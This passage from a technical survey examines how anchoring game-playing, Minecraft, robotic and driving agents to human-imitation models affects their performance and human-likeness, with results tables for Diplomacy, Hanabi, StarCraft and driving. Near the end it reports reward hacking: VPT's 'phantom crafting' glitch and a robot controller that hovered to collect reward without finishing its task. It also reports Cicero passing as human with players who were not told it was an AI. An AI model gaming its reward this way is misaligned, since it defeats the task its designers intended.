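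For each setting, Jacob and colleagues ran 700 games with one search agent and six copies of the imitation model. They also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs.

| Agent | λ | Score against six imitation models | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | – | 14.3% (parity) | 8–10% |
| piKL-hedge | 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| piKL-hedge | 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
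| piKL-hedge | 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| piKL-hedge | 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| piKL-hedge | 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Unanchored hedge | 0 | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At λ = 0.1 the agent scores about one and a half times parity and predicts human orders as accurately as the imitation model does, with about the same cross-entropy. So, as in chess and Go, the agent can gain some performance without getting worse at predicting human play. But this gain is only 7 percentage points over parity, compared with 38 at the highest-scoring setting. Unlike in chess and Go, search in Diplomacy never clearly improved the prediction of human play.

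Against the imitation models, the score peaks at λ = 0.001 and falls as the anchor gets weaker. That agent beats unanchored hedge by 6 percentage points and predicts about 6 points more of the human orders. Removing the anchor made the agent slightly weaker in Diplomacy, whereas in chess and Go, every weakening of it that Jacob and colleagues tested made the agent stronger.

This result needs careful interpretation because the six opponents are copies of the anchor, which gives an agent anchored to it an accurate model of every opponent. In the mixed pool, the advantage over unanchored hedge shrinks to about one point. Each score has a standard error of 0.7, so that gap is too small to establish a difference.

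Unanchored hedge still depends on the imitation model, which proposes the 30 actions it chooses among, so it can't do anything people would find bizarre. DORA learned to propose its own actions, and its most likely orders match only 29.1% of human orders. Another self-play agent, which used a human imitation model at the start of training and limited how much the training could change its choices, matched 37.8%. Using human data at the start of training evidently doesn't keep an agent close to human play if nothing constrains it to stay close afterward.

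### Diplodocus: predicting people while playing more freely

In piKL-hedge, a single λ has to describe how closely the other players follow human habits and also limit the agent's own choices. Bakhtin and colleagues separated these two roles in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the search, every player draws a λ at random from a set of values. Players who draw a large λ behave like the imitation model, while those who draw a small one look harder for the best move. This prepares the agent to play with a mix of both kinds of people.

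The agent, Diplodocus, draws the other players' λ values with equal probability from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. If one action improves the expected final score by a tenth of a percentage point over another, a player with λ = 0.1 raises the better action's odds by 1%, while a player with λ = 0.0001 multiplies them by about 22,000. Diplodocus uses a stronger anchor, λ = 0.01, only on the first turn, to get varied openings that resemble human ones.

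So the agent chooses its final orders with almost no anchoring, and the human data mainly affect what it expects from others. The data also affect what it learns in training. Diplodocus trained by self-play much as DORA did, except that the search on each turn used DiL-piKL with a fixed imitation model as the anchor. Its value network therefore learned what positions are worth when play continues in a strong but still recognizably human way. The Diplodocus-Low version trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the Diplodocus-High version with 0.01 and 0.1.

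Bakhtin and colleagues then held a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including agents, that played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
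| Highest-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

DORA is superhuman in the two-player game, but its 13% here is just under parity, which makes it roughly an average player. The two versions of Diplodocus each scored about twice as much. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot.

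BRBot was trained to find the best reply it could to six copies of the imitation model, with no anchor keeping its own play close to human behavior. It scored 10 points more than DORA, which suggests that an agent can get much of the benefit of human data by using it to predict the other players, without imitating them.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which, and their comments suggest what BRBot still lacked. One described BRBot as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", signaling friendship to every neighbor at once, which conveyed nothing to any of them, and then attacking when it saw a chance. It probably did this because such signals work on the imitation model, even though they don't work on people. The same expert wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", for example by expecting a neighbor not to attack when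 a vindictive person would.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed about which version. Two rated Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, and the third called it very weak. One of the two who rated it highly said it made some plays "you would not expect from a human player" that were better than what a person would do.

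Diplodocus-High's closeness to human play is harder to quantify. During training, its policy network kept predicting human orders accurately as its score rose, while the unanchored agents became less accurate. But this measurement covers only the policy network, not the final search with λ = 0.0001 that selects the orders.

A test among programs gives a clearer comparison of training methods. In games with a fixed population of other agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, DORA scored 13%, and an agent that started from human imitation and then trained by self-play without an anchor scored 15%. Most of the benefit of human data was lost without the anchor. The population favored Diplodocus, though, because five of its eight agents also used DiL-piKL.

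### Cicero: the same method with conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) described Cicero, which combines a language model with this kind of planning. The data came from about 125,000 online games, 40,000 of them with dialogue.

Cicero's anchor policy depends on the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero plays France and has proposed a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and keeps its armies on the coast. The planning then weighs what a player has written against what would benefit that player, so Cicero gives less weight to promises that run against the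 other player's interests without using a separate lie detector.

For its own orders, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ × ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003, which is smaller than the λ it uses to predict other players. With this setting, it will choose an action that people would take a hundred times less often than an alternative if the action adds more than 1.4 percentage points to its expected score. The search selects orders for Cicero and for the player it is addressing, and the language model writes a message that fits them. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict those orders or reveal too much.

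Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league, where the other players weren't told that they were playing with an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the points and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, but that comparison exaggerates Cicero's advantage, because seven players split a fixed total and a higher score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of the points.

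Bakhtin and colleagues credited the result to planning that kept the dialogue largely honest and helpful. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), tested how much the dialogue contributed. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. All three sent full natural language, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games, for 60 games each. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

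Copies of Cicero share the same model of how players behave, so they may need to talk less than strangers do. The same researchers therefore ran 24 games with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so about 14 wins would be expected if everyone played equally well. Better evidence is that, for each of the seven countries, Cicero ended with more supply centers on average than the people who played that country. The averages were 7.9 against 1.0 for Austria and 4.1 against 3.9 for Italy.

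People were more persuasive than Cicero. When a person had planned a different move, suggestions from other people succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 11% for suggestions from Cicero. Players also suspected 14% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although an automatic check found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. About half of the broken commitments flagged by that check were false alarms.

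The players in these games knew that Cicero was taking part, and they learned to recognize it. Their guesses reached an F1 score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. In the original league, no message during the games showed that anyone thought they were playing an AI. An agent can therefore pass as human when nobody is looking for a machine, even if it is easy to identify once people start looking.

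Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy. This fits the evidence from Diplodocus, because Cicero's strategy module includes its model of human players, and an agent can predict people well without persuading them.

### Hanabi: removing mistakes and staying predictable

Jacob and colleagues also tested anchored search in Hanabi. They trained an imitation model on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The games' average score was 15.88. Their algorithm, piKL-SPARTA, builds on an existing search method, SPARTA. A second network predicts which cards the player might be holding. For each legal action, the search simulates the rest of the game many times from those predicted hands, with the imitation model playing both sides, and averages the final scores. The agent then applies the exponential tilt to the imitation model, using these averages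 as the values.

The table shows the scores when both players search. In the first score column, the agents sample actions from their policies, and in the second they always take the most likely action. The penalty weights are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25, so a λ of 2 corresponds to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Accuracy at predicting people | Score, sampled actions | Score, most likely action |
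|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| λ = 10 | about the same | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| Unanchored search | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

Anchored search with λ = 2 raises the score from 8.81 to 21.63 and lowers accuracy by about one point, but most of that gain is possible without search. The imitation model scores 19.72 if it takes its most likely action instead of sampling. Sampling is especially harmful in Hanabi because a few improbable actions in a long game can use up all three lives and erase every point. The fairer comparison is between 19.72 without search and 22.93 with it, a gain of 3.2 points. At λ = 10, the gain is 2.3 points, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

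In the games themselves, the search seems to correct the imitation model's play. Jacob and colleagues report that it avoided many of the model's mistakes, especially those that would have lost the game outright, but otherwise kept the same strategies and human-like signals.

The last row is more surprising. Unanchored search can always choose the action with the highest estimated value, yet it scores lower than every anchored version that takes the most likely action. This is because it does worse when both players use it. It scores 22.78 when one player searches and the other follows the imitation model, but 19.98 when both search. With λ = 0.5, the score instead rises from 23.07 to 23.72 when both search.

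When searching, each player assumes that the partner acts like the imitation model. If both players search without an anchor, this assumption is wrong and each misreads the other's hints. An anchor keeps both players close enough to the imitation model for each to make useful predictions about the other, which raises the score.

A second cause is the network that predicts the hidden cards. It was trained on the imitation model's games and becomes less reliable when play departs from them. When exact calculation replaced these predictions, a single unanchored searcher scored 23.49, more than a single anchored searcher that used the network. So the anchor helps partly by keeping the agent in situations where its estimates are reliable.

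### Hanabi with human partners

All of these scores come from programs paired with programs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested an agent with real partners. Their method, piKL3, has three steps:

1. Anchored search with a range of λ values generates 250,000 new games, and a new model learns from them to imitate players of different strengths. It scores about 22 to 23 with itself.
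2. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to be a good partner for that model, with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for departing from the original human imitation model.
3. During play, a search with λ = 2 checks the agent's choices for serious mistakes. Its anchor is the agent from the second step, so this last penalty holds the agent to its own training and not directly to human play.

The baseline was an unanchored agent trained to be the best partner for the plain imitation model. It also used human data, but only to model its partner.

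In the first trial, 56 volunteers each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had each played for more than 500 hours.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
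| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents did better than the human experts overall, although the margins of error are wide, and the difference between the two agents is far too small to be meaningful. The last row is more relevant to conventions, because two experts who had never discussed a strategy scored 23.14 together, well above what either agent scored with experts. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and that its members mostly play on other websites than the one that supplied the training data. The agents were therefore anchored to, or trained with, a model of a different group of players from the experts they were paired with.

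In the second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games each. The average score was 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the baseline, and the share of perfect games was 32% against 23%. Neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). It is also unclear which steps caused any improvement, because they were not tested separately. These trials are therefore only suggestive evidence that anchoring an agent's own behavior helps human partners.

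The evidence that knowing something about people helps is stronger. According to Hu and colleagues, agents that learned to coordinate without human data score around 16 when paired with an imitation model of people, while piKL3 and the baseline score around 23.

### Why closeness pays with partners

An agent with a perfect model of people would need no anchor. It could calculate and play the best reply to how people really behave, and any added penalty could only lower its score. In partner games, this best reply would often look human anyway, because people reward behavior they understand. In the signal example, the agent that maximizes its score with people uses the signal that 90% of them use, so the reward itself keeps the agent near human behavior, as it does for a car among human drivers.

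Models of people are imperfect, and an unanchored agent learns to exploit their flaws. The Hanabi baseline scored 23.19 with the imitation model it trained with and 16.73 with the volunteers. Some of the drop occurred because the volunteers included beginners, but Hu and colleagues also suspect that the agent had adapted to quirks of the model. An anchor discourages this, since actions that work only with a flawed model tend to be ones that people rarely take. The anchor helps most when two actions have nearly the same estimated value and what people usually do is the better basis for choosing.

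This protection doesn't require an agent to stay very close to human play. Diplodocus and Cicero both chose their own orders with small penalty weights, and the best Hanabi score came with a loss of more than seven points of accuracy. The agents only needed to remain understandable to their partners, so they could still play better than those partners.

In purely adversarial games, an agent gains nothing from being understood. An anchor can still help a weak search by pointing it to sensible moves, as it did for Maia, but that benefit fades as the search improves, leaving only the performance lost by staying close to the anchor. For two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues proved that an opponent can gain at most λ × ln(1/p) by exploiting the anchored policy, where p is the smallest probability the anchor gives to any action. At λ = 0.1 and p = 1 in 1,000, this bound is 0.69, a large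 part of the value of a game. They confirmed that a stronger anchor made the policy easier to exploit in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which two players secretly divide coins among several fields, although the anchor was uniform random play and not a model of people.

Whether self-play from scratch is enough seems to depend on how much a game calls for cooperation, not on the number of players. In their Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it was enough for superhuman poker at tables with several players, and suggest that this is because poker offers few chances to cooperate. DORA's results fit the same explanation. Its strange habits did it no harm in the two-player game, but with seven players it needed allies who could understand them.

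## StarCraft and Minecraft: human demonstrations in long tasks

In Diplomacy and Hanabi, staying close to human play helps an agent because its partners have to understand it. In long tasks, staying close to human behavior can help even an agent that works alone. When reward comes only after thousands of actions, an agent that starts with random behavior may never receive any, so it has nothing to learn from. Human behavior already leads to the reward, so an agent that stays close to that behavior has a chance of finding it.

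Minecraft shows how hard the search can be. Players gather materials in a world of blocks and turn them into tools, usually starting with wood. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, or about three seconds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance of doing this at 1 in 2^60, roughly one in a billion billion, for an agent that presses the button at random half the time. An imitation model that holds the button down with 99% probability at each step would succeed 55% of the time.

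An agent that starts from an imitation model can still lose skills before it gets far enough to use them, because reinforcement learning changes the whole network while teaching the first rewarded steps. This is called catastrophic forgetting. A penalty for diverging from the imitation model's behavior protects those skills until they begin to earn reward.

The penalty also guides exploration. When an anchored agent assigns equal value to its options, it chooses among them as the anchor would, so it explores like a person instead of pressing keys at random. A penalty can't raise the highest reward available to an agent, but in practice it can help training get closer to that reward.

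### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, seeing only part of the map. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10^26 possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent whose main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

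They give an example of why random exploration fails in StarCraft. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Flying units might be better, but the agent will lose more often if it builds them without knowing how to use them. To discover their value, it would have to build them and use them skillfully over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

AlphaStar's training therefore began with an imitation model, which learned first from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, and then from 16,000 wins at a much higher level. Reinforcement learning started from this model, with a KL penalty for departing from it throughout.

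The researchers also gave the agent strategies to follow, each taken from a human game. A strategy consisted of the first 20 buildings and units the player made and a record of what the player had during the game. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for matching the strategy. A KL penalty on single actions does little to preserve a whole strategy, because a few early choices can decide which one the agent follows. Rewarding the agent for following many different human strategies kept it practicing all of them.

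Opponents came from a league of current and past agents, some of which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

To measure what each use of human data added, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of the agent on one map, with one of the game's three races. Each row from the third onward adds one element to the row above.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
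| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| With the KL penalty added | 1400 |
| With human build orders and unit records added | 1540 |

Zero on this scale is the rating of a program that never acts. The game's built-in "very easy" opponent rates 418 and its "elite" opponent 603, so the agent without human data was weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation model's rating by 464 points with the penalty, but by only 84 without it.

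A 400-point lead on this scale means winning about 73% of games by the paper's formula, or 84% by an approximation it also gives, compared with 91% for chess Elo. The test opponents had also learned from human data, which puts an agent with unfamiliar habits at a disadvantage. All versions had the same limited training budget, so the 149 figure doesn't show how well an agent could do without human data if it trained much longer.

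The full agent played anonymously on the game's official server and earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation model alone averaged 3,699, above 84% of them. AlphaStar was therefore much stronger than the imitation model that anchored it, but not clearly better than the best people. Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, was rated about 6,335.

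### Video PreTraining

StarCraft's servers store every command a player gives, but most recordings of Minecraft are ordinary videos that don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of this data to infer which action the player took between video frames. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model can also use later frames. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.

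They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained an imitation model, VPT, on the result. Without further training, VPT made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on videos of people starting new worlds produced an "early-game" version that made 2.5 times as many as the original VPT.

The early-game model was then trained with reinforcement learning on a harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. This requires a long chain of tools and materials, and experienced players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned reward for each item along the way and trained for about 1.4 million episodes of 12,000 steps each.

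The penalty weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, reaching about 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. Baker and colleagues had found that a high weight stopped the agent from pursuing reward properly, while a low one failed to protect its skills. Shrinking the weight protected the skills early on and let the agent depart from human behavior later.

| Item | Agent's success rate | People given the same goal |
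|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent did better than people at the first two items and much worse at the last. When trained without the penalty, it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and it stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. The early-game model could already produce all four items. The researchers tried five learning rates for this version and reported the best result, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the failure. Still, each result comes from a single training run. An agent that started from random behavior earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

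A penalty for departing from the anchor can preserve the anchor's skills but can't supply one it almost never uses, so the anchor itself has to come close enough to success. When reinforcement learning started from the general VPT model instead of the early-game version, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that the general model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed.

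VPT's penalty uses the anchor-to-agent divergence. This direction suits this purpose because the penalty grows quickly when the agent stops doing things that people do, as happens when it forgets a skill.

### Later agents, with and without human data

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. It learns a model of how the game responds to its actions, then practices inside that model. It found at least one diamond in each of ten training runs within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play.

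The researchers had made exploration easier in other ways, though. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. DreamerV3 also didn't have to hold a button down for as long to break blocks, and it earned reward for each of 12 items leading up to the diamond. Still, at the end of training it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of its episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes. VPT obtained one in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes with the harder controls, but it had practiced far more and had learned from human videos. So an agent can find diamonds without human data, but none in this comparison did so reliably.

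In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, the next version, entirely on the recordings of paid players collected for VPT, without exploring the real game. They first trained an imitation model, then improved it with reinforcement learning inside a learned simulation of the game. In this second stage, they penalized the agent for departing from the imitation model, with a constant penalty weight of 0.3.

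In hour-long episodes, this raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% for iron pickaxes and from zero to 0.7% for diamonds. In successful episodes, the average time to an iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The improvement came on items that the imitation model often failed to obtain. There was no gain for logs, which it already collected in 99.6% of episodes.

The penalty in Dreamer 4 is measured from agent to anchor, so it mainly discourages actions that people almost never take. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction to keep the agent's behavior reasonable. It probably also keeps the simulation reliable, since the human recordings it was trained on contain little data on what happens when a player behaves very differently. The anchor had a similar benefit in Hanabi. But every Dreamer 4 variant in the comparison used the penalty, so the results don't show how much of the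 gain depended on it.

An agent for another strategy game, Generals.io, learned without human data. Players capture territory and move armies across a grid to find and take the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by self-play, with reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io has much simpler commands than StarCraft, so random play probably reaches useful positions far more often. As in chess and Go, self-play was enough for superhuman strength once the agent could find ways to win.

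*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of language model agents has since completed Minecraft with no instructions about the game, no library of skills and no planned route. This is weak evidence for learning without people, because language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. They may not need recordings of human play because that writing already describes what players are supposed to do.

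These results suggest that a human anchor mainly reduces how much an agent has to explore. An agent may be able to do without the anchor if the controls are simple, rewards come often enough, or it learns about the task from another source. Its final skill doesn't necessarily depend on staying near human behavior, and VPT shrinks its penalty over time on the assumption that staying close eventually becomes unnecessary.

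### A robot arm with ten demonstrations

Robots face the same exploration problem, and random movements can also damage them. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trained an imitation model on ten demonstrations of a remote-controlled robot arm putting corn in a pot. It then improved the robot's behavior with best-of-*n* sampling, using 100 practice attempts per task.

This is a strict form of anchoring, because the robot can only choose among movements that its imitation model proposes. Practice improved the success rate of an ordinary imitation model by only 10%. A second model, trained to also reflect uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, improved by 30%, probably because it proposed a wider range of useful movements for the same selection method to choose from.

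Removing such limits can make an agent worse at its task even as its reward rises. *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026) describes a robot arm controller that imitated another program instead of a person. Reinforcement learning with no constraint to keep the controller near its training data raised its reward from −594 to −51 per episode, but the arm settled on its target in only 14 to 15% of trials, compared with about 93% for versions trained by imitation. The controller had learned to hover near the target, which the reward favored.

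A penalty isn't always needed to prevent this kind of failure. In the robot tasks in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), starting from an imitation model could be enough to keep training stable.

### How far the trained agents are from people

The reports on AlphaStar, VPT and Dreamer 4 give no figure for how far the final agents' choices are from people's, and we can't infer one from how well the agents play. In theory, an agent could always beat its own imitation model while diverging from it by only 0.69 nats per game, or less than 0.001 nats per action in a game of a thousand actions. AlphaStar's real divergence could be close to that or hundreds of times larger.

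There is some indirect evidence that AlphaStar's play resembled a human's. Wünsch judged that its control of units was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. However, he had worked on the project, and part of the resemblance came from fixed rules. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. These rules limit inhuman speed and attention whether or not the agent's strategy is human.

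For VPT, the evidence points toward larger departures from human behavior. Its anchor already differed from human players, who do nothing in 35% of frames. The researchers removed those frames from the training data because earlier models had learned to stand still most of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes how the agent learned "phantom crafting", a glitch that let it collect the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one or spending the materials. A human player would have no reason to do this, since they need a table they can use.

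Measuring the distance would have taken little extra work. Baker and colleagues had already tested their imitation models on human recordings kept out of training. Running the same test on the agent before and after reinforcement learning would have shown how much worse it became at predicting what people do, at least in the situations those recordings cover.

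## Driving: self-play held near human drivers

Researchers who train simulated drivers measure how far their agents are from people, because they have large collections of recorded traffic for comparison. Driving also suits the question because a simulated car can earn its full reward by arriving without a crash, even if it drives far above normal speed or leaves almost no gap to the next car. Many policies therefore earn nearly the same reward, but only some look human. If the penalty for deviating from human behavior only has to select one of those, the agent should lose very little performance.

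As in Diplomacy and Hanabi, self-play can produce conventions that fail with people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play agents have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Copies of an agent may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because their responses to each other are predictable.

### The first anchored drivers

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested an anchor in Human-Regularized PPO (PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm). The anchor was a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They trained agents on 200 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings. Each simulated car earned a reward of 1 for coming within two meters of the recorded car's final position. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road.

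They then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes in two kinds of traffic. In one, copies of the agent drove all the cars. In the other, the agent drove one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements. Most studies of this kind use such *replayed traffic* as a stand-in for human drivers.

| Agent | Goals reached among copies | Collisions among copies | Goals reached in replayed traffic | Collisions in replayed traffic |
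|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Unanchored | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Anchored | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play agents reach about the same number of goals when each drives among copies of itself. In replayed traffic, the unanchored agent collides almost twice as often as the anchored one. The anchored agent collides about as often as the imitation model in that traffic, but reaches far more goals.

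On the 200 training scenes, both self-play agents reached 93% of their goals when driving among copies of themselves. The anchored agent left the road in 3.5% of cases and collided in 3.0%, compared with 3.1% and 4.0% for the unanchored one. The 60% cut in path error mentioned earlier comes from these scenes, where the error on the study's scale was 0.54 for the anchored agent, 1.32 for the unanchored one and 0.31 for the imitation model. The penalty closed about three quarters of the gap to the imitation model with almost no loss of reward.

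Anchoring may reduce performance slightly more than that comparison suggests. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training ten times on 50 scenes, the anchored agents, driving among copies of themselves, averaged a 91.1% goal rate and a 5.0% collision rate, compared with 93.6% and 3.3% for the unanchored agents.

The anchor helped most where cars had to coordinate. In the training scenes, 73% of the recorded vehicles never crossed another vehicle's path. When paths crossed, the unanchored agent collided 40 to 65% of the time in replayed traffic. The anchored agent's collision rate was only about 5 to 8 points higher in replayed traffic than among copies of itself.

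### A traffic model as the anchor

An imitation model that reaches fewer than half of its goals is a weak anchor, and much better models of traffic exist. *SMART* (2024) describes one that works like a language model. It divides driving into short pieces of movement and predicts the next piece for every vehicle in the scene. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this type as the anchor for self-play. The traffic model takes the whole scene as input, while each agent observes only what is within 50 meters. Five times a second, the traffic model gives a probability for each movement an agent could make, and training penalizes the agent when its own probabilities diverge from these.

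They compared agents using the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Like the realism scores described earlier, it compares each recording with many simulated runs, in this case 32 versions of the next eight seconds. If *p* is the probability that these versions give to the recorded value of a feature such as speed, the score for that feature is

*exp(average of ln p over all time steps)*

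This is the cross-entropy converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The total score combines the features.

| Agent | Realism | Path error, closest version |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play anchored to a simple imitation model | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| Self-play anchored to a traffic model | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K (SMART with further training in simulation) | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

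The agent anchored to the traffic model also collided and left the road less often than either SMART or CAT-K. It has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million for CAT-K.

Anchoring the agent to a better traffic model did not make it much more realistic. The agent anchored to the smallest model scored 0.732, closer to human driving than the model itself, which scored 0.636. Agents anchored to better models also scored around 0.73. Chang and colleagues attribute the agent's improvement over its anchor to practice, since an agent that acts in the simulator can correct errors that its anchor makes.

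They also tried replacing the penalty with a reward for choosing movements that the traffic model considers likely. This increased the path error from 14.4 to 21.1 meters, while the KL penalty reduced it to 4.1. The definition of KL divergence helps explain the difference:

*KL(π‖τ) = average of −ln τ(a) − entropy of π*

The likelihood reward covers only the first part of the KL penalty, so an agent trained on it alone does best by always choosing the movement the anchor gives the highest probability. The entropy term offsets this by rewarding varied behavior. With the full KL penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for arriving, and realism rose slightly to 0.74.

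### Thirty minutes of driving and 63 years of practice

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human driving data an anchor needs. They trained imitation models on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of recordings, using only the human drivers of Waymo's own cars, whose positions the data record most accurately. Agents then trained from scratch by self-play, with only the simple reward for safe arrival described at the start. Training covered 20 billion decisions, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

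Training penalized the anchor-to-agent divergence in every situation the agent encountered, with a weight of 0.075. The penalty is in the training loss, not the reward, so its weight isn't directly comparable with the λ values in Diplomacy or Hanabi.

The main test used replayed traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A trip succeeds if the agent arrives without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving toward it, which excludes cases where a replayed car hits the agent from behind. The SMART model in this comparison was trained on the full dataset of 500,000 scenes and had further training in simulation.

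| Agent | Human driving used | Success | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Unanchored | none | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

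An anchor based on half an hour of human driving cuts at-fault collisions by two thirds. The success rate hardly changes, because the anchored agent leaves the road more than twice as often. The share of its collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, falls from 23.3% to 2.0%.

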